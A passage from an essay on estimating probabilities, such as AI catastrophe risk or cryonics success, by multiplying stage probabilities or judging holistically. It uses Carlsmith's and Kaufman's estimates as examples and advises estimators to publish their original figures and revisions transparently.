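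This is the best evidence that it helps to diagnose a disagreement before averaging the results, since most of the gain came from the reasons rather than the numbers. But the model that used the reasons had learned from thousands of resolved questions which kinds of reasons are reliable. Someone estimating AI risk has no such training, so she shouldn't expect the same benefit from rereading her notes.

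### What analysts did with their own numbers

Besides trying low and high estimates for his premises, Carlsmith built a rough model that drew each premise's probability from a range. The results spread a little less widely than his 1% to 40%, but he noted that the model missed some of the correlations. A model that draws each premise separately will rarely pick six low values together, whereas a person who feels generally hopeful may lower all six. The mean and median of such a model's results can also differ a lot, so analysts should say which one they report. If totals of 1%, 5% and 40% were equally likely, the median would be 5% and the mean about 15%.

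His central figure varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, which is easier to understand in terms of odds. Halving the odds of every premise gives 0.9%, and raising them by 40% gives 9.9%. A change of mood too small to notice in any one answer could therefore move the overall estimate across nearly the whole range. He added that one might find the variation towards higher risk especially worrying.

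In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He announced the change in notes added to the report, but gave no reason for it and no new probabilities for the premises. Readers therefore can't tell whether he had become slightly more worried about everything, had doubled his probability for premise 3, or now gave more weight to catastrophes outside the premises. Someone who disagreed with the new figure would have to guess which premise to argue about, although the original report had listed six premises to avoid this.

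Soares also left a gap open, since he didn't adjust his premises to raise the 77% that he thought too low.

Kaufman's first estimate of whether cryonics would work included so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a commenter noticed this and Kaufman fixed it in a later version. The mistake is easy to make because 30% may seem a modest allowance for unforeseen problems, but four such entries imply a 76% chance that at least one happens. If the correct chance of failure from other causes had been 25%, the mistake would have cut his estimate of success to a third of what it should have been. Any estimator with more than one "other" entry should combine them and judge the total directly, which takes a minute.

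Yudkowsky still thought the rebuilt model was a trick that biased the answer by naming many ways to fail. Fixing one inconsistency doesn't show that the rest of the model is sound. But before he built the model, Kaufman guarded against fooling himself by choosing the probability of success at which he would sign up for cryonics. He says he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had been high enough.

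Results that disagree don't need to be reconciled if they all fall on the same side of a decision threshold. If the estimator in the worked case would support stricter safety rules at any risk above 2%, then 5%, 12% and 20% all lead to the same decision. If she would support them only above 15%, only the 20% estimate favors stricter rules, so she has to work through the disagreement.

### Publishing the result

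Once she has finished, she can publish a single reconciled number or all of the numbers she started with.

A single number is easier to use than three. Someone deciding how much to spend on reducing a risk has to assume a particular size for it. The estimator also knows the faults of her three versions better than her readers do. If she publishes 5%, 12% and 20% without comment, readers who want to dismiss the risk or raise the alarm will quote whichever figure suits them.

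Readers who see only "10%" can't tell how much the answer depended on the method. They don't know that the estimator's first holistic estimate was four times the first product of her stage probabilities, or that her final figure depends on a changed opinion about regulators. A reader who thinks regulators would in fact respond well to a disaster needs the stage probabilities to work out their own total. And if three numbers agree only because the estimator adjusted them to match, reporting only that they agree exaggerates the evidence.

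She should publish the single number for people who have to act on it, along with the original three figures and each revision. In the worked case, she can do this in a few lines: "About 10% by 2070. My first estimates were 5%, 12% and 20%. Most of the difference came from counting different outcomes. I also raised one stage from 40% to 55% because I had assumed regulators would succeed there, though I had already assumed in an earlier stage that they would fail." When she changes her mind later, she should publish the new stage probabilities as well as the new total.

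The record also guards against the temptation to adjust the stages until they match an answer she already prefers. Someone who wants Carlsmith's premises to give 10% instead of 5% can easily add seven points here and eight there, and each new figure will look as reasonable as the old one. The product and the holistic estimate will then agree, but the agreement is worthless as evidence because she produced it on purpose.

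She can guard against this by accepting a revision only if she could have justified it without knowing the other totals. For example, she could revise a score because she had assumed regulators would succeed after they had already failed, but not because the product was too low. She should write the reason down before recalculating, and look equally hard for mistakes that would widen the gap. She should also check which way the revisions move the total. In the worked case, the total for the list of routes went down, then up, then down again. If every revision had moved it towards the same number, she would have needed to ask a colleague to score the stages without telling them the number.
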